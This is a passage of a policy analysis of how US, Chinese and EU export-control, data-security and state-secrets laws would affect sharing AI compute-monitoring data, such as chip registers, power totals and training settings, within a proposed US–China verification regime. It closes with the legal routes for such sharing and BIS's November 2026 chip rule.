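The number of restricted recipients could grow in January 2027. In September 2025 BIS published its Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that the rule adds stakes together, so it covers a company with two listed owners holding 30% and 20%. Control through board seats alone does not bring a company under the rule. Before the rule, a legally separate subsidiary could receive items without a licence if it was not itself listed.

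BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026)), when the current US–China trade truce ends. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States agreed to the suspension in return for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earths. The law firm warns that BIS could bring the rule back without further notice, and that exporters must still pay attention to ownership in the meantime.

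If the rule returned, it could affect a Chinese cloud company that ran servers for the national data centre, or a subsidiary that maintained the monitoring devices. It would probably not affect the AI safety association, which has members rather than shareholders. The larger problem for a pooled system is that whether the rule applies depends on trade negotiations. A contractor that could lawfully receive unlisted technology on 9 January might need a licence for it two days later because of a dispute over minerals.

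### Designing monitoring methods together

Joint work on verification protocols fits the standards exemption well. American engineers, BAAI and Huawei might write a common format for the signed reports in which chips identify their firmware, and a procedure for testing power meters. BIS defines a standard as a document that provides, "for common and repeated use", rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and related processes. The engineers could exchange drafts and EAR99 technology without a licence if they intended to publish the result.

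The encryption part of the exemption would help, because chips would need cryptography to sign their reports. The group could probably share an example version of the signing code. But the exemption does not cover technology for developing or producing advanced AI chips. If the Chinese engineers had to understand an American chip's security circuits for a protocol to work, the chip maker would probably still need a licence to explain them.

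Like the fundamental research exclusion, the exemption would not apply to any part of a protocol that the two governments kept secret, and American participants working on that part would again have to check who else was taking part. BIS treats a standard as published if any interested member of the public can pay and join, so a standards body may charge for its documents or membership. A protocol that only member governments could read would not qualify.

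The exemption would also cover some of the testing. A commenter told BIS about "plugfests," private events where competitors connect unreleased products to find out why they don't work together. Engineers could do the same with an American server and a Chinese monitoring device. The exemption expressly includes procedures for checking that products conform to a standard, though the limits on the type of technology still apply.

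### Why the exemption would not cover the data

An operator could argue that the exemption also covers the regular reports, because it includes "applying" a published standard and does not require the exchanged information to become public. If the reporting format were a published standard, each quarterly report would in a sense apply it, and BAAI could receive the operator's unlisted training settings without a licence.

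BIS's explanation of the 2024 rule counts against this reading. When a commenter asked for clearer protection for data exchanged in conformity checks, BIS replied that the definition already covered it "provided it is for the purpose of standards-development activities". A quarterly report would instead serve to show that a state is keeping an agreement. The exemption also concerns standards for products and the processes connected with them, while much of the report would describe what an operator did with its chips. BIS could still interpret the exemption more broadly, since the regulation's wording is wider than BIS's explanation of it, but an operator would be unwise to rely on that without asking BIS.

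Even the broad reading would help with only a few data fields. Chip counts and power totals don't need the exemption, and chip design files aren't eligible for it. It might cover training settings, but only once the operator had established that they were EAR99 technology. It might not cover a detailed wiring plan, because the plan could count as technology for building a listed computer, which the exemption excludes. An operator that wanted to send the settings or the plan to BAAI would have to classify them first and then, in most cases, apply for a licence.

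## Chinese and European rules on sending technical data abroad

Chinese law gives Beijing more power to withhold monitoring data than US law gives Washington. It can cover chip counts and site addresses, which the EAR probably do not, and it leaves most decisions to officials. The EU's rules are closer to the American ones. If a pooled system kept its data in a European city, as the CTBTO does in Vienna, EU, US and Chinese law could all apply to the same file.

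### What China's export law covers

China's main export law, the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), came into force in December 2020. It covers military, nuclear and dual-use goods, technologies and services, along with "technical materials and other data related to the items".

The words "related to" in China's rules are looser than the American tests of "necessary" and "required" information. A log of how often a listed machine breaks down relates to the machine, even if nobody could build one from it. But the item the data relates to generally has to be on China's control list or under a temporary control, so whether most data is controlled depends as much on the list as on the definition.

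Under Chinese law, controlled data is exported when it leaves mainland China or when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides it to a foreigner. The second case resembles the American deemed-export rule, but it depends on the sender's nationality. A Chinese analyst in Vienna who showed a controlled Chinese chip document to a French colleague would be exporting it.

The State Council, China's cabinet, added detail in a regulation that took effect in December 2024. The regulation treats transfers through "donation, exhibition, cooperation, assistance, and other means" as exports, according to *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Sharing data free of charge under a treaty would therefore count as an export.

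China's Commerce Ministry has 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide on a licence application, and longer if the State Council has to approve it. An ordinary licence covers one export to one user. If a cluster's quarterly declaration contained controlled data, the operator would have to apply again every 13 weeks and could wait nine weeks for each decision. A general licence lasts up to three years, so it could cover twelve declarations. To get one, the operator would need an internal compliance system, a record of past exports and fairly fixed recipients.

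China can withdraw such conveniences for a single country. In August 2026 the Commerce Ministry ended them for exports of drones, drone parts and related technology to the United States, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's trade digest of 10 August.

Recipients must promise not to pass controlled items to anyone else without the ministry's permission. A monitoring body that received a Chinese network plan under licence could not forward it to the US government unless the ministry agreed.

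### Controls on unlisted items and visits

The Chinese government can also impose temporary controls on items that are not on the list. These controls last up to two years and can be extended twice, for a maximum of six years. Exporters also need a licence for any unlisted item if they know, should know or have been told by the authorities that it may endanger China's "national security or interest".

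That last power resembles the one BIS used to send Anthropic an "is informed" letter, but its basis is much wider, because a Chinese official sending a similar notice to a Chinese AI company would need to cite only a national interest. The National People's Congress gave applicants who are refused a licence the right to request an administrative review, whose result is final.

The 2024 regulation also restricts foreign inspections. A Chinese company that receives a foreign government's request for an on-site inspection "related to export controls" must report it immediately and may not agree without the ministry's consent. The fine for agreeing without consent can reach 3 million yuan (about $440,000).

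This rule clearly covers American officials who want to check whether exported chips are where they should be. It probably does not cover inspectors from an international body, since they would not represent a foreign government. But under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would represent the United States and China directly, and counting Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre could look very much like an export-control check.

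### The catalogue of restricted technologies

China has a separate and older list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. It covers know-how transferred through trade, investment or patents. For restricted technology, a company needs a letter of intent from the authorities before it negotiates, then a final permit before the transfer (Taipei Times, 2020).

Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) reports that the December 2023 revision cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134, deleting 34, adding four and changing 37. Further changes in July 2025 concerned batteries, gallium and lithium.

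The AI entry has also narrowed. It once covered AI interfaces in general, including speech recognition and technology for waking a device by voice. Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022) describes a proposal to limit it to interfaces for Chinese and minority languages. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, confirms that the current entry has this limit and warns against reading it as a control on all AI technology.

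The catalogue would therefore matter little for a register of chips or a total of computing operations, but it could apply to the training method of a Chinese speech model. In that case, the developer would need the letter of intent before discussing terms for sharing the method.

### "Important data" and requests from foreign authorities

The Data Security Law of 2021 covers much more, because it defines data as any record of information, technical or not. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a Stanford translation, sets out two protected classes. Regions and ministries list "important data" based on the harm a leak would cause. "Core" data, which concerns national security or the "lifelines" of the economy, gets stricter protection.

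Companies in China generally have to pass a government security assessment before they send important data abroad. In March 2024 the internet regulator eased this requirement by letting companies treat data as ordinary unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that it is important. A chip count may therefore be ordinary data today, but a ministry could make it important data by adding it to a catalogue. The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021, official translation) sets a fine of up to 10 million yuan for serious cases of unlawfully sending important data abroad.

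Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body that requests it, unless Chinese authorities approve. According to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), this covers all data, including data that is not "important".

An international secretariat may not count as a law-enforcement body, but the draft AI treaty would give the US government everything the secretariat received, and BIS has enforcement agents. A cautious Chinese operator would therefore ask for approval before sending data. Article 36 also requires Chinese officials to handle foreign requests according to China's treaties, so a monitoring agreement could settle how they treat the secretariat's requests.

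The Chinese government has recently started to forbid companies to answer particular foreign investigations. Under rules in force since April 2026, it can declare that a foreign measure improperly asserts jurisdiction over China, and nobody may then carry out the measure or help with it. The Shenzhen centre's digest of 24 August 2026 describes two uses of the rules, both against EU inquiries into foreign subsidies. One protected Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, and the other protected JD.com, a retailer that was buying the German electronics group Ceconomy. China's Justice Ministry said the EU had demanded broad and unnecessary information from inside China.

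Neither case involved AI, but the method would work just as well if the EU asked a Chinese developer for its training records. A Chinese company can apply for permission to cooperate within set limits.

### State secrets

The Data Security Law leaves state secrets to a separate statute, the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China's legislature revised in 2024. The secrets it covers include matters of defence, foreign affairs, science and technology, and economic development. Officials classify information at one of three levels, and sending classified information abroad without approval is illegal.

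US export rules leave open whether harmless facts can become sensitive in combination. China's revised state secrets law addresses this by requiring government bodies to protect data that becomes a state secret when combined or linked. A complete national register of data centre sites, chips and power use could therefore be secret, even if a single site's address is not. A pooled monitoring system is meant to build such a register, so this law may be the greatest legal obstacle on the Chinese side.

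China, like any government, can also declassify its own information. The statute gives Beijing a reason to refuse to share, but would not stop it if it wanted to.

### The cluster declaration under Chinese law

The table applies these laws to the 100,000-chip declaration used earlier for the US rules, but for a cluster in China. No known official ruling covers such a declaration, so the entries are an interpretation.

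| Field | Chinese rules most likely to apply | Could Beijing withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Site | State secrets for military and government sites, important data for others | Yes |
| Chip model, count and serial numbers | Important data, if a ministry lists them, or state secrets | Yes |
| Power draw and total operations | Important data, if a ministry lists them | Yes, though one site's totals reveal little |
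| Network layout | Dual-use controls | Yes |
| Firmware attestation logs | Dual-use controls, rules on security flaws | Yes, in part |
| Training configuration | Catalogue entry for Chinese-language interfaces, controls on unlisted items | Yes |
| Hashes of weights | None obvious | Hard to justify |
| Chip design files | Dual-use controls or state secrets | Yes |

Beijing might most want to withhold the data fields that US law does not restrict. A count of Huawei's AI chips would show Washington how many advanced chips China can make despite American controls on chip-making equipment. The serial numbers of Nvidia chips could show which distributor had let them reach China illegally, and BIS could then put the operator on the Entity List. A Chinese ministry could lawfully refuse to release either the count or the serial numbers.

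Chinese rules from 2021 on flaws in network products also restrict incident reports. They bar anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American hospital through a flaw in another company's software, the Chinese company could describe the flaw to the software's maker but not to the hospital. The rules would still allow it to send the hospital an alert that left out the flaw.

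The legal risk also falls on individuals. Since September 2026 the authorities have been able to stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken export control or technology export rules and might endanger the country's industrial or technological security. According to legal commentary in the Shenzhen centre's digest of 10 August, this ban has no maximum length, whereas bans on other grounds last six months to three years. A Chinese engineer on loan to a monitoring body would have good reason to get written approval for every technical conversation. The same order lets officials refuse visas to foreigners on China's sanctions lists, which could keep out an inspector.

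China applies its export rules more strictly to some groups than to others. In a study funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues find that the controls affect universities differently from companies, and that the government has kept its tools flexible enough to allow openness where it wants it. Joint research on monitoring methods may therefore be easier than exchanges between AI developers.

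### Meta's purchase of Manus

In April 2026 China blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a general-purpose AI agent. Press reports before the decision focused on export controls, but the government does not appear to have used them to block the deal.

Engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 developed the early version of Manus. In mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, and in December it announced that it was joining Meta. The press put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the companies never confirmed a figure. In January China's Commerce Ministry was considering whether moving the staff and technology to Singapore and selling to Meta required an export licence, according to Verdict's *China reviews Meta-Manus deal over technology transfer concerns*. The report's sources did not consider Manus vital technology and expected no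 drastic action.

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

According to the analysis published by Chambers, the office that reviews the security of foreign investment made the decision on the Meta-Manus deal under the rules for that review. In January the Commerce Ministry had also listed export control, technology exports and data transfers as subjects to assess, but it never announced a finding on any of them. Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that the concerns probably included the transfer of algorithms and of data connected with China. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because the government gave no reasons.

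An investment review would not apply to a monitoring agreement, because nobody buys anything. The case still matters for a pooled system, because Beijing treated technology developed in China as its concern even after the company had moved abroad. A Chinese developer with a data centre in Singapore might therefore have to follow Chinese instructions as well as local law when reporting the centre's data to a monitoring body.

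Unwinding the deal took months. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August, Manus told its users that it would delete some of the data created during the deal. A state that left a pooled system would find it even harder to recover its data, because every other member would already have a copy.

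### A data centre in Vienna

If the monitoring body stored its data in Vienna, the EU's dual-use Regulation 2021/821 would apply. Under the regulation, emailing listed technology to someone outside the EU, making it available to them online, or describing it to them over the telephone is an export. Letting Beijing download a controlled file from a portal would therefore require an export authorisation.

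The EU defines technology as "specific information necessary" for developing, producing or using goods. The American wording is similar because both come largely from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use items. Site addresses, chip counts and power totals should be outside the EU rules for the same reasons they are outside the EAR.

The EU controls do not apply to technology "in the public domain", meaning technology that anyone may pass on without restriction. As in the United States, this exclusion would rarely cover data that a pooled system kept confidential.

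The EU also exempts basic scientific research, but only if its main purpose is to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and it has no specific practical aim. The American exclusion has no such test. A project to estimate the size of a training run from power readings has a practical aim, so European and Chinese scientists might need permission to exchange controlled technology in their drafts, even if they planned to publish everything.

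European law is less strict about foreign staff. The regulation has no general deemed-export rule, so a Chinese analyst in Vienna could usually read a controlled German document at her desk without this counting as an export. Technical help to visitors from outside the EU can need permission, but mainly where it would support weapons or certain military uses.

### Whether immunity would exempt the organisation

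The 1946 convention on the privileges of the United Nations exempts the UN from "prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports" of articles for its official use, and makes its premises and archives inviolable. Host countries' agreements with other international bodies generally follow this model.

An AI monitoring body could argue that distributing data to its members is its official business, and that the exemption covers controlled files as well as cameras and computers. This argument has some force, but the word "articles" fits equipment better than emails. The EU regulation does not appear to contain a general exemption for international organisations either. It would be safest to mention technology and electronic transfers in the host agreement.

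Even without such a clause, Austria would struggle to enforce the regulation against the organisation, because officials could not search its servers and prosecutors could not charge it unless it waived its immunity. That immunity would not protect companies. If a German operator uploaded a controlled wiring plan, knowing that the portal would automatically pass it to Beijing, the authorities could treat the operator as the exporter.

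Austria could not solve this alone, because signing a host agreement would not exempt companies from an EU regulation. It could license exports by organisations established in Austria, but other member states would license their own companies, so operators in Frankfurt and Amsterdam might receive different answers about the same form.

### American technology sent on from Vienna

Under the EAR, American technology stays subject to US law wherever it goes. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which can need its own licence.

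If BIS licensed an American company to send part of a chip design to the monitoring body in Vienna, the body would need a licence for a re-export to China before forwarding the file to a ministry in Beijing, unless the first licence already allowed it. Storing the file in Europe would not change its origin. If the company knew from the start that the file would go on to Beijing, BIS could treat the upload to Vienna as an export to China.

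Austrian immunity would give the body little protection from US export controls. BIS could refuse to license further transfers to it, and the American company would still face penalties. The deemed re-export rule would still apply to the body's staff.

If the secretariat wrote a report combining American and European technology, the EAR would usually not apply to sending it to China as long as controlled American content made up no more than 25% of its value. Anyone relying on this rule for technology must first report the calculation to BIS. The rule would be hard to apply to monitoring data, which has no market price.

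None of this affects information that was already outside the EAR. An American chip count, for example, could go from Vienna to Beijing as freely as a CTBTO recording does now.

China claims a similar power under its 2024 regulation, which lets the Commerce Ministry apply Chinese export controls when someone abroad transfers certain Chinese items or foreign products made with Chinese technology. The secretariat could need permission from the United States, China and an EU member state before sending anyone a technical report that compares an American security module with a Huawei one.

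| Question | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What information do the rules cover? | Information necessary for making or using an item | Data related to controlled items, plus important data and state secrets | Information necessary for making or using listed goods |
| Does publication remove the controls? | Usually, with exceptions for some encryption | The export law has no general exclusion | Yes |
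| Is showing a file to a foreign colleague at home an export? | Yes, if the technology is controlled | Yes, if the data is controlled | Generally no |
| When can officials restrict unlisted items? | For certain end uses and recipients, or by letter | When national security or interests may be at risk | Mainly for weapons, military and surveillance uses |
| Do the rules follow the data abroad? | Yes | Yes, for controlled items | Not generally, though a licence can set conditions |

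### The states that make the chips and tools

An AI chip design contains information from several countries. An American company may design the chip, but a Taiwanese factory usually makes it, using Dutch and Japanese machines and often South Korean memory. Each supplier's government could have a say in whether a complete set of manufacturing files goes to a monitoring body.

According to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, the allies it covers have weaker export control powers than the United States or China. None has a real equivalent of the American rules that reach foreign products made with US technology, but they can add items to their control lists without waiting for an international agreement. In June 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for more chip-making equipment, using a clause of the EU regulation that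 lets member states control extra items for reasons of public security. In the same year Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment under its 1949 foreign trade law.

Japan went further in August 2026, when it began to require a separate licence for each export of certain equipment for advanced chip packaging, the stage at which factories join processors and memory. Later that month it introduced controls on precision machine tools. These controls cover design technology, installation and remote technical support, so a Japanese engineer advising a Chinese factory by video call may need a licence.

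Taiwan and South Korea also treat some chip know-how as a national asset. Taiwan's list of core technologies includes methods for making the most advanced chips, and its National Security Act punishes people who pass them to China. South Korea requires companies to get approval or notify the government before exporting certain core technologies, including some for memory chips. CSIS found no ally that had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies the way the US Entity List does. In June 2025, however, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to its own entity list.

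These laws would seldom affect a system that collected only chip counts and power totals, but they would matter if inspectors asked for layout files or factory test data, for example to check a chip for hidden functions. Sharing the Taiwanese factory's methods would then require Taiwan's approval as well as an American licence.

Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so their shipping records would be one of the best checks on a global chip register. But Beijing would almost certainly oppose Taiwan joining a treaty body as a state, and without Taiwan as a member, the body could not require those records. It would have to rely on the American and other companies that order the chips to report what they had received.

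## Legal routes for sharing AI monitoring data with China

US export law could already allow controlled technology about advanced AI chips to be shared with China under paragraph (b) of License Exception GOV, which covers official programmes with foreign governments. This applies only if a US agency sends the data or takes responsibility for it. BIS can withdraw the permission without notice, so a lasting pooled system would need a more durable basis, either a new exemption from BIS or an act of Congress.

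### How proposals for an AI agreement treat export controls

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would use export controls against countries that don't join. Members would deny those countries AI chips and the equipment for making them, and could add sanctions and visa bans. China would be one of the two leading members, so these controls would work in its favour, whereas it is the main target of current American controls.

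The draft would also require the central technical body to approve every planned transfer of AI chips, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Beijing could therefore stop an American company from shipping chips to Britain, and Washington could stop Huawei from shipping chips to Malaysia. American exporters would need this approval as well as any BIS licence.

The articles on training runs and the chip register do not explain how US law would let an American company's data reach Beijing. The commentary's open-ended list of sensitive material that inspectors might find in training data includes health records, classified information, trade secrets and bank data, but does not mention controlled technology. The commentary does cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 as a precedent for making private companies comply with a treaty.

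Taiwan's factories would be awkward to bring into a treaty body, so Scher and colleagues suggest following a precedent from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement might bring Taiwanese shipping records into a chip register without Beijing having to accept Taiwan as a member state.

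Bloomfield and colleagues treat export law as an obstacle, though they write about biological safety testing, not a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal barriers out of their comparison of eight monitoring designs. Baker and colleagues, at RAND, are mainly concerned with secrecy, but the trusted machines they look for would also ease the export-law problem by reducing the amount of controlled technology that crosses a border.

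Scher and colleagues expect governments to build up to their proposed treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. In those early stages, two governments would exchange limited data before any international body existed. Paragraph (b) suits that arrangement better than it suits a permanent pool.

### The exception for official programmes

Paragraph (b) of the eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* lets a US agency export items, including technology and software, to carry out a government programme with foreign governments or international organisations. The programme must be "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". The paragraph has no list of eligible countries, so China is not excluded. A note bars most controlled items from going to the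 military, police or intelligence services of a few governments, such as Iran's.

The regulation does not define "authorized by law". BIS has determined that a Space Act Agreement, which NASA uses to work with outside partners, qualifies. This suggests that a programme does not need a treaty, and that an agency's own statutory authority may be enough. "By other means" presumably refers to means other than export licensing. A separate licence adds little if the President already decides whether a programme goes ahead.

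No similar determination exists for an AI programme. A lawyer could argue that the new dialogue with Beijing qualifies because the President has authority over foreign relations. But the two governments have published only a few sentences about it, and an operator that sent controlled technology on that basis would be taking a risk. BIS could settle the question by adding a sentence to the regulation, as it did for NASA.

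The simplest way to use the paragraph would be for an agency to send the data itself. For example, American operators could give their quarterly declarations to the Commerce Department, which would check them, compile a national declaration and send it to Beijing. The department would then be exporting the data for its own programme. It could not just forward the operators' files, because the paragraph does not apply when an agency acts as a "transmittal agent" for someone outside the government, even for security reasons.

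Company engineers could take part under contract. The paragraph covers people who give an agency scientific or technical support if they work in a government facility or under the direct supervision of a government employee. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, its engineers could join a call with Beijing over the incident channel from a government office and explain the cause. The agency would need contracts with the likely companies before an incident.

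A company can also export directly in support of a government agreement or arrangement, but it must meet stricter conditions:

- The agreement must be in force, or the arrangement in operation.
- The head of the responsible agency, or a delegate, must authorise the company in writing to use the exception. The authorisation must name the items, the recipients and any limits on releasing technology to foreigners.
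- The company must have a contract with a US agency to provide the items.
- The items must not be on the control list for chemical or biological weapons reasons.

The contract requirement fits a defence supplier better than a cloud company, which would be reporting because a monitoring agreement required it. An agency could still sign short contracts with the few companies that run very large clusters. The exclusion of biological items is a more serious problem, since it could stop companies from sending transcripts of tests for biological weapons risk. An agency could send those transcripts itself, because the provision for agencies does not have this exclusion.

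Two shorter provisions in paragraph (b), read alone, would each let a department send a network plan to Beijing with very little paperwork. One authorises exports on the written request or directive of the Defense or Energy Department. The other authorises transfers of technology under a contract with any US agency, if the contract provides for them and they do not include know-how for developing or producing certain military items. But paragraph (b) as a whole is meant to serve the US government's own needs, and BIS might object to a department using it as a general route to China.

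An agency could not make an export that a statute forbids, whichever provision it used, so Congress could stop an exchange with China by banning it.

### Mixed membership and advanced chips

Paragraph (c) of the exception covers "cooperating governments", meaning those of one group of US partners plus Singapore and Taiwan. A civil intergovernmental organisation qualifies only if all its members do, which rules out the United Nations.

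This rule exists because an organisation that pools data may pass it on to every member, so permission to send data to the organisation would amount to permission to send it to the least trusted member government. Without the rule, a country that could not receive American technology directly could get it by joining an organisation that receives it.

A monitoring body made up of the United States, Japan and Taiwan could use paragraph (c), but could no longer do so once China joined. Even without China, the body could not use the paragraph to receive encryption items or a certain category of cybersecurity items. The source code for a chip's security module might be in either group.

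A separate section of the regulations, eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, as in force in July 2026, restricts licence exceptions for advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and the related software and technology. Only a few exceptions remain available for China, including License Exception GOV, but only its paragraph (b).

The permissions for nuclear inspectors, cooperating governments and the OPCW therefore do not authorize sending advanced-chip technology to China. If BIS copied the OPCW paragraph for AI inspectors and changed nothing else, the new paragraph would not authorize it either, even though this is the data and the country that matter most. BIS would also have to add the new paragraph to the list in section 740.2.

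The November 2026 chip rule amended this part of the regulations, so anyone planning to use paragraph (b) would need to check the current wording. Some other restrictions in section 740.2 could also affect a monitoring system:

- No exception is available if a party to the transaction is on BIS's Unverified List, a separate list from the Entity List.
- Items in the temporary 0Y521 category can use only the part of paragraph (b) for US agencies, unless BIS writes a specific exception for them. If BIS put an AI model in that category, as Mayer Brown suggested, companies could not rely on the provision for agreements.
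- The exception cannot release data under another agency's exclusive control, such as military technical data covered by the ITAR.

BIS may also suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice to protect national security or foreign policy interests, and it can stop an individual transaction at any stage. It could therefore end a quarterly exchange between uploads, which would put the United States in breach of its agreement with China.

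### Five routes compared

The routes differ most for data that is or may be controlled, such as a detailed wiring plan or the source code of a security module. Sharing chip counts and power totals probably requires none of these routes.

| Route | What it needs | What it could cover | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | BIS's approval for each exporter | Any data subject to the EAR, including data for listed recipients | Delay or refusal |
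| Publication | The owner's consent | Simplified network plans and training settings | Everyone can read the data, and nobody can recall it |
| GOV, paragraph (b) | An official programme and an agency to run it | Most controlled data, including advanced-chip technology for China | BIS can withdraw it without notice |
| New exemption on the OPCW model | A BIS rule that also amends section 740.2 | The data fields and recipients it names | BIS can withdraw it, and it does not reach ITAR data |
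| Statute implementing a treaty | A treaty and an act of Congress | Anything Congress allows, including ITAR data | Years of delay, and exclusions that Congress adds |

**An ordinary licence** is the only existing route that would reliably reach an organisation on the Entity List, such as BAAI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's policy on China makes it a poor choice for advanced-chip technology, because the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased reviews only for certain chips. Licences would suit a few unusual requests better than a regular exchange, because every operator would have to apply and could receive different conditions.

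Publication remains an option only for the few fields that operators are willing to show their competitors.

Paragraph (b) is the best route for a pilot. It could allow a joint test of power meters at one American and one Chinese data centre, or an explanation of a serious incident, without a new law. It could also cover the source code that Chinese inspectors would want to examine, because it does not have the encryption exclusions in the paragraphs for nuclear inspectors and cooperating governments. American officials might still not want to release that code. A programme that ran for years under paragraph (b) would depend on each new administration's willingness to continue it.

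**A new exemption** would suit a permanent body, and BIS could write one quickly. Its 1999 rule for chemical inspectors and its November 2026 chip rule both took effect on the day they were published. License Exception GOV also has a paragraph for the International Space Station, on which the United States works with Russia, so BIS has been willing to write permissions for a single project that includes a rival. However, BIS would need to know which body would receive the data, and no such body exists yet.

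Unlike BIS, Congress could pass a statute that requires companies to report, allows the release of some military technical data, limits the power to withdraw permission, and compensates companies whose secrets leaked. This can take years. In the chemical weapons case, the exemption came in 1999, six years after the treaty. Congress would probably also want the President to be able to keep inspectors out of some data centres, as he can with chemical plants.

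The routes can be used in sequence. An agency could begin with an exchange under paragraph (b), BIS could write an exemption once a monitoring body existed, and Congress could pass a statute if the agreement became a treaty. Negotiators would also learn from the early exchanges which data fields were useful enough to justify a permanent permission.

### The November 2026 chip rule

BIS's new rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, just as Washington and Beijing were starting to talk about AI risks. Companies in China had been renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad, where the controls on shipments to China did not clearly apply.

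According to the US law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, and linked sites can count together towards it. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,824 each. At full speed, that many chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 15 days.

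The American threshold is therefore far too high for an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Their draft would register any cluster of more than 16 H100s, about a 47th of the American threshold. An older control can also apply to smaller data centres. BIS now interprets it as covering chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power.

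The rule also makes private companies collect some of the information that a monitoring body would want. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chip exporters must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew about a prohibited use. These checks help to show who is using the chips, while a chip register records where they are. But the information would go to American suppliers and, on request, to BIS, and China would receive nothing in return.

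This could make other countries less willing to join a pooled system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations for the companies involved. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American-owned businesses there. If Malaysia reported to a monitoring body that a local data centre was training models for a Chinese company, the US government might use the report as evidence for penalties against that data centre.

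The same rule made model weights, one kind of monitoring data, easier to share. It formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and removed 4E091, the unenforced control list entry for model weights. The list now has no entry specifically for advanced model weights, so an operator could probably send a checkpoint to an ordinary recipient in China without a licence. BIS could still require a licence by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. The checkpoint would reveal far more about American AI than the wiring plan that might need a licence.

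The rule also weakens BIS's old guidance on cloud services, which inspectors might have relied on. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to that widely cited guidance. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more power from Congress, but it issued the rule without waiting for the bill.

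The rule concerns chips and does not cover querying an AI model over the internet. Even so, a tester in Beijing who relied on the old cloud guidance to query an American model would have a weaker legal position than before, because BIS has now shown that it will use its existing authority to control remote access to computing hardware. No court has yet decided whether that authority extends to remote access.

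BIS also reinterpreted rules already in force. Its older control covers chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in China. Holland & Knight reports that BIS now claims this phrase was never limited to shipments to the entity itself, and advises companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data-centre deals "significant but contestable". Operators who classified their monitoring data as outside the EAR might worry that BIS will reinterpret those definitions too. A formal classification or a written exemption would protect them better than their own lawyers' reading of the definitions.

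The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. The Treasury, which helped to tighten the chip rules, is also closely involved in the AI dialogue with Beijing, which covers AI safety. Bessent has been describing the dialogue's agenda in public.

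The administration evidently sees no contradiction between these policies. It can argue that China has its own reasons to prevent AI accidents and does not need American chips as a reward. But Beijing has threatened countermeasures over the rule, and it could easily refuse to share data. An exemption for monitoring would probably have to come from the same officials in the Treasury and the National Security Council, whatever BIS staff thought of it.

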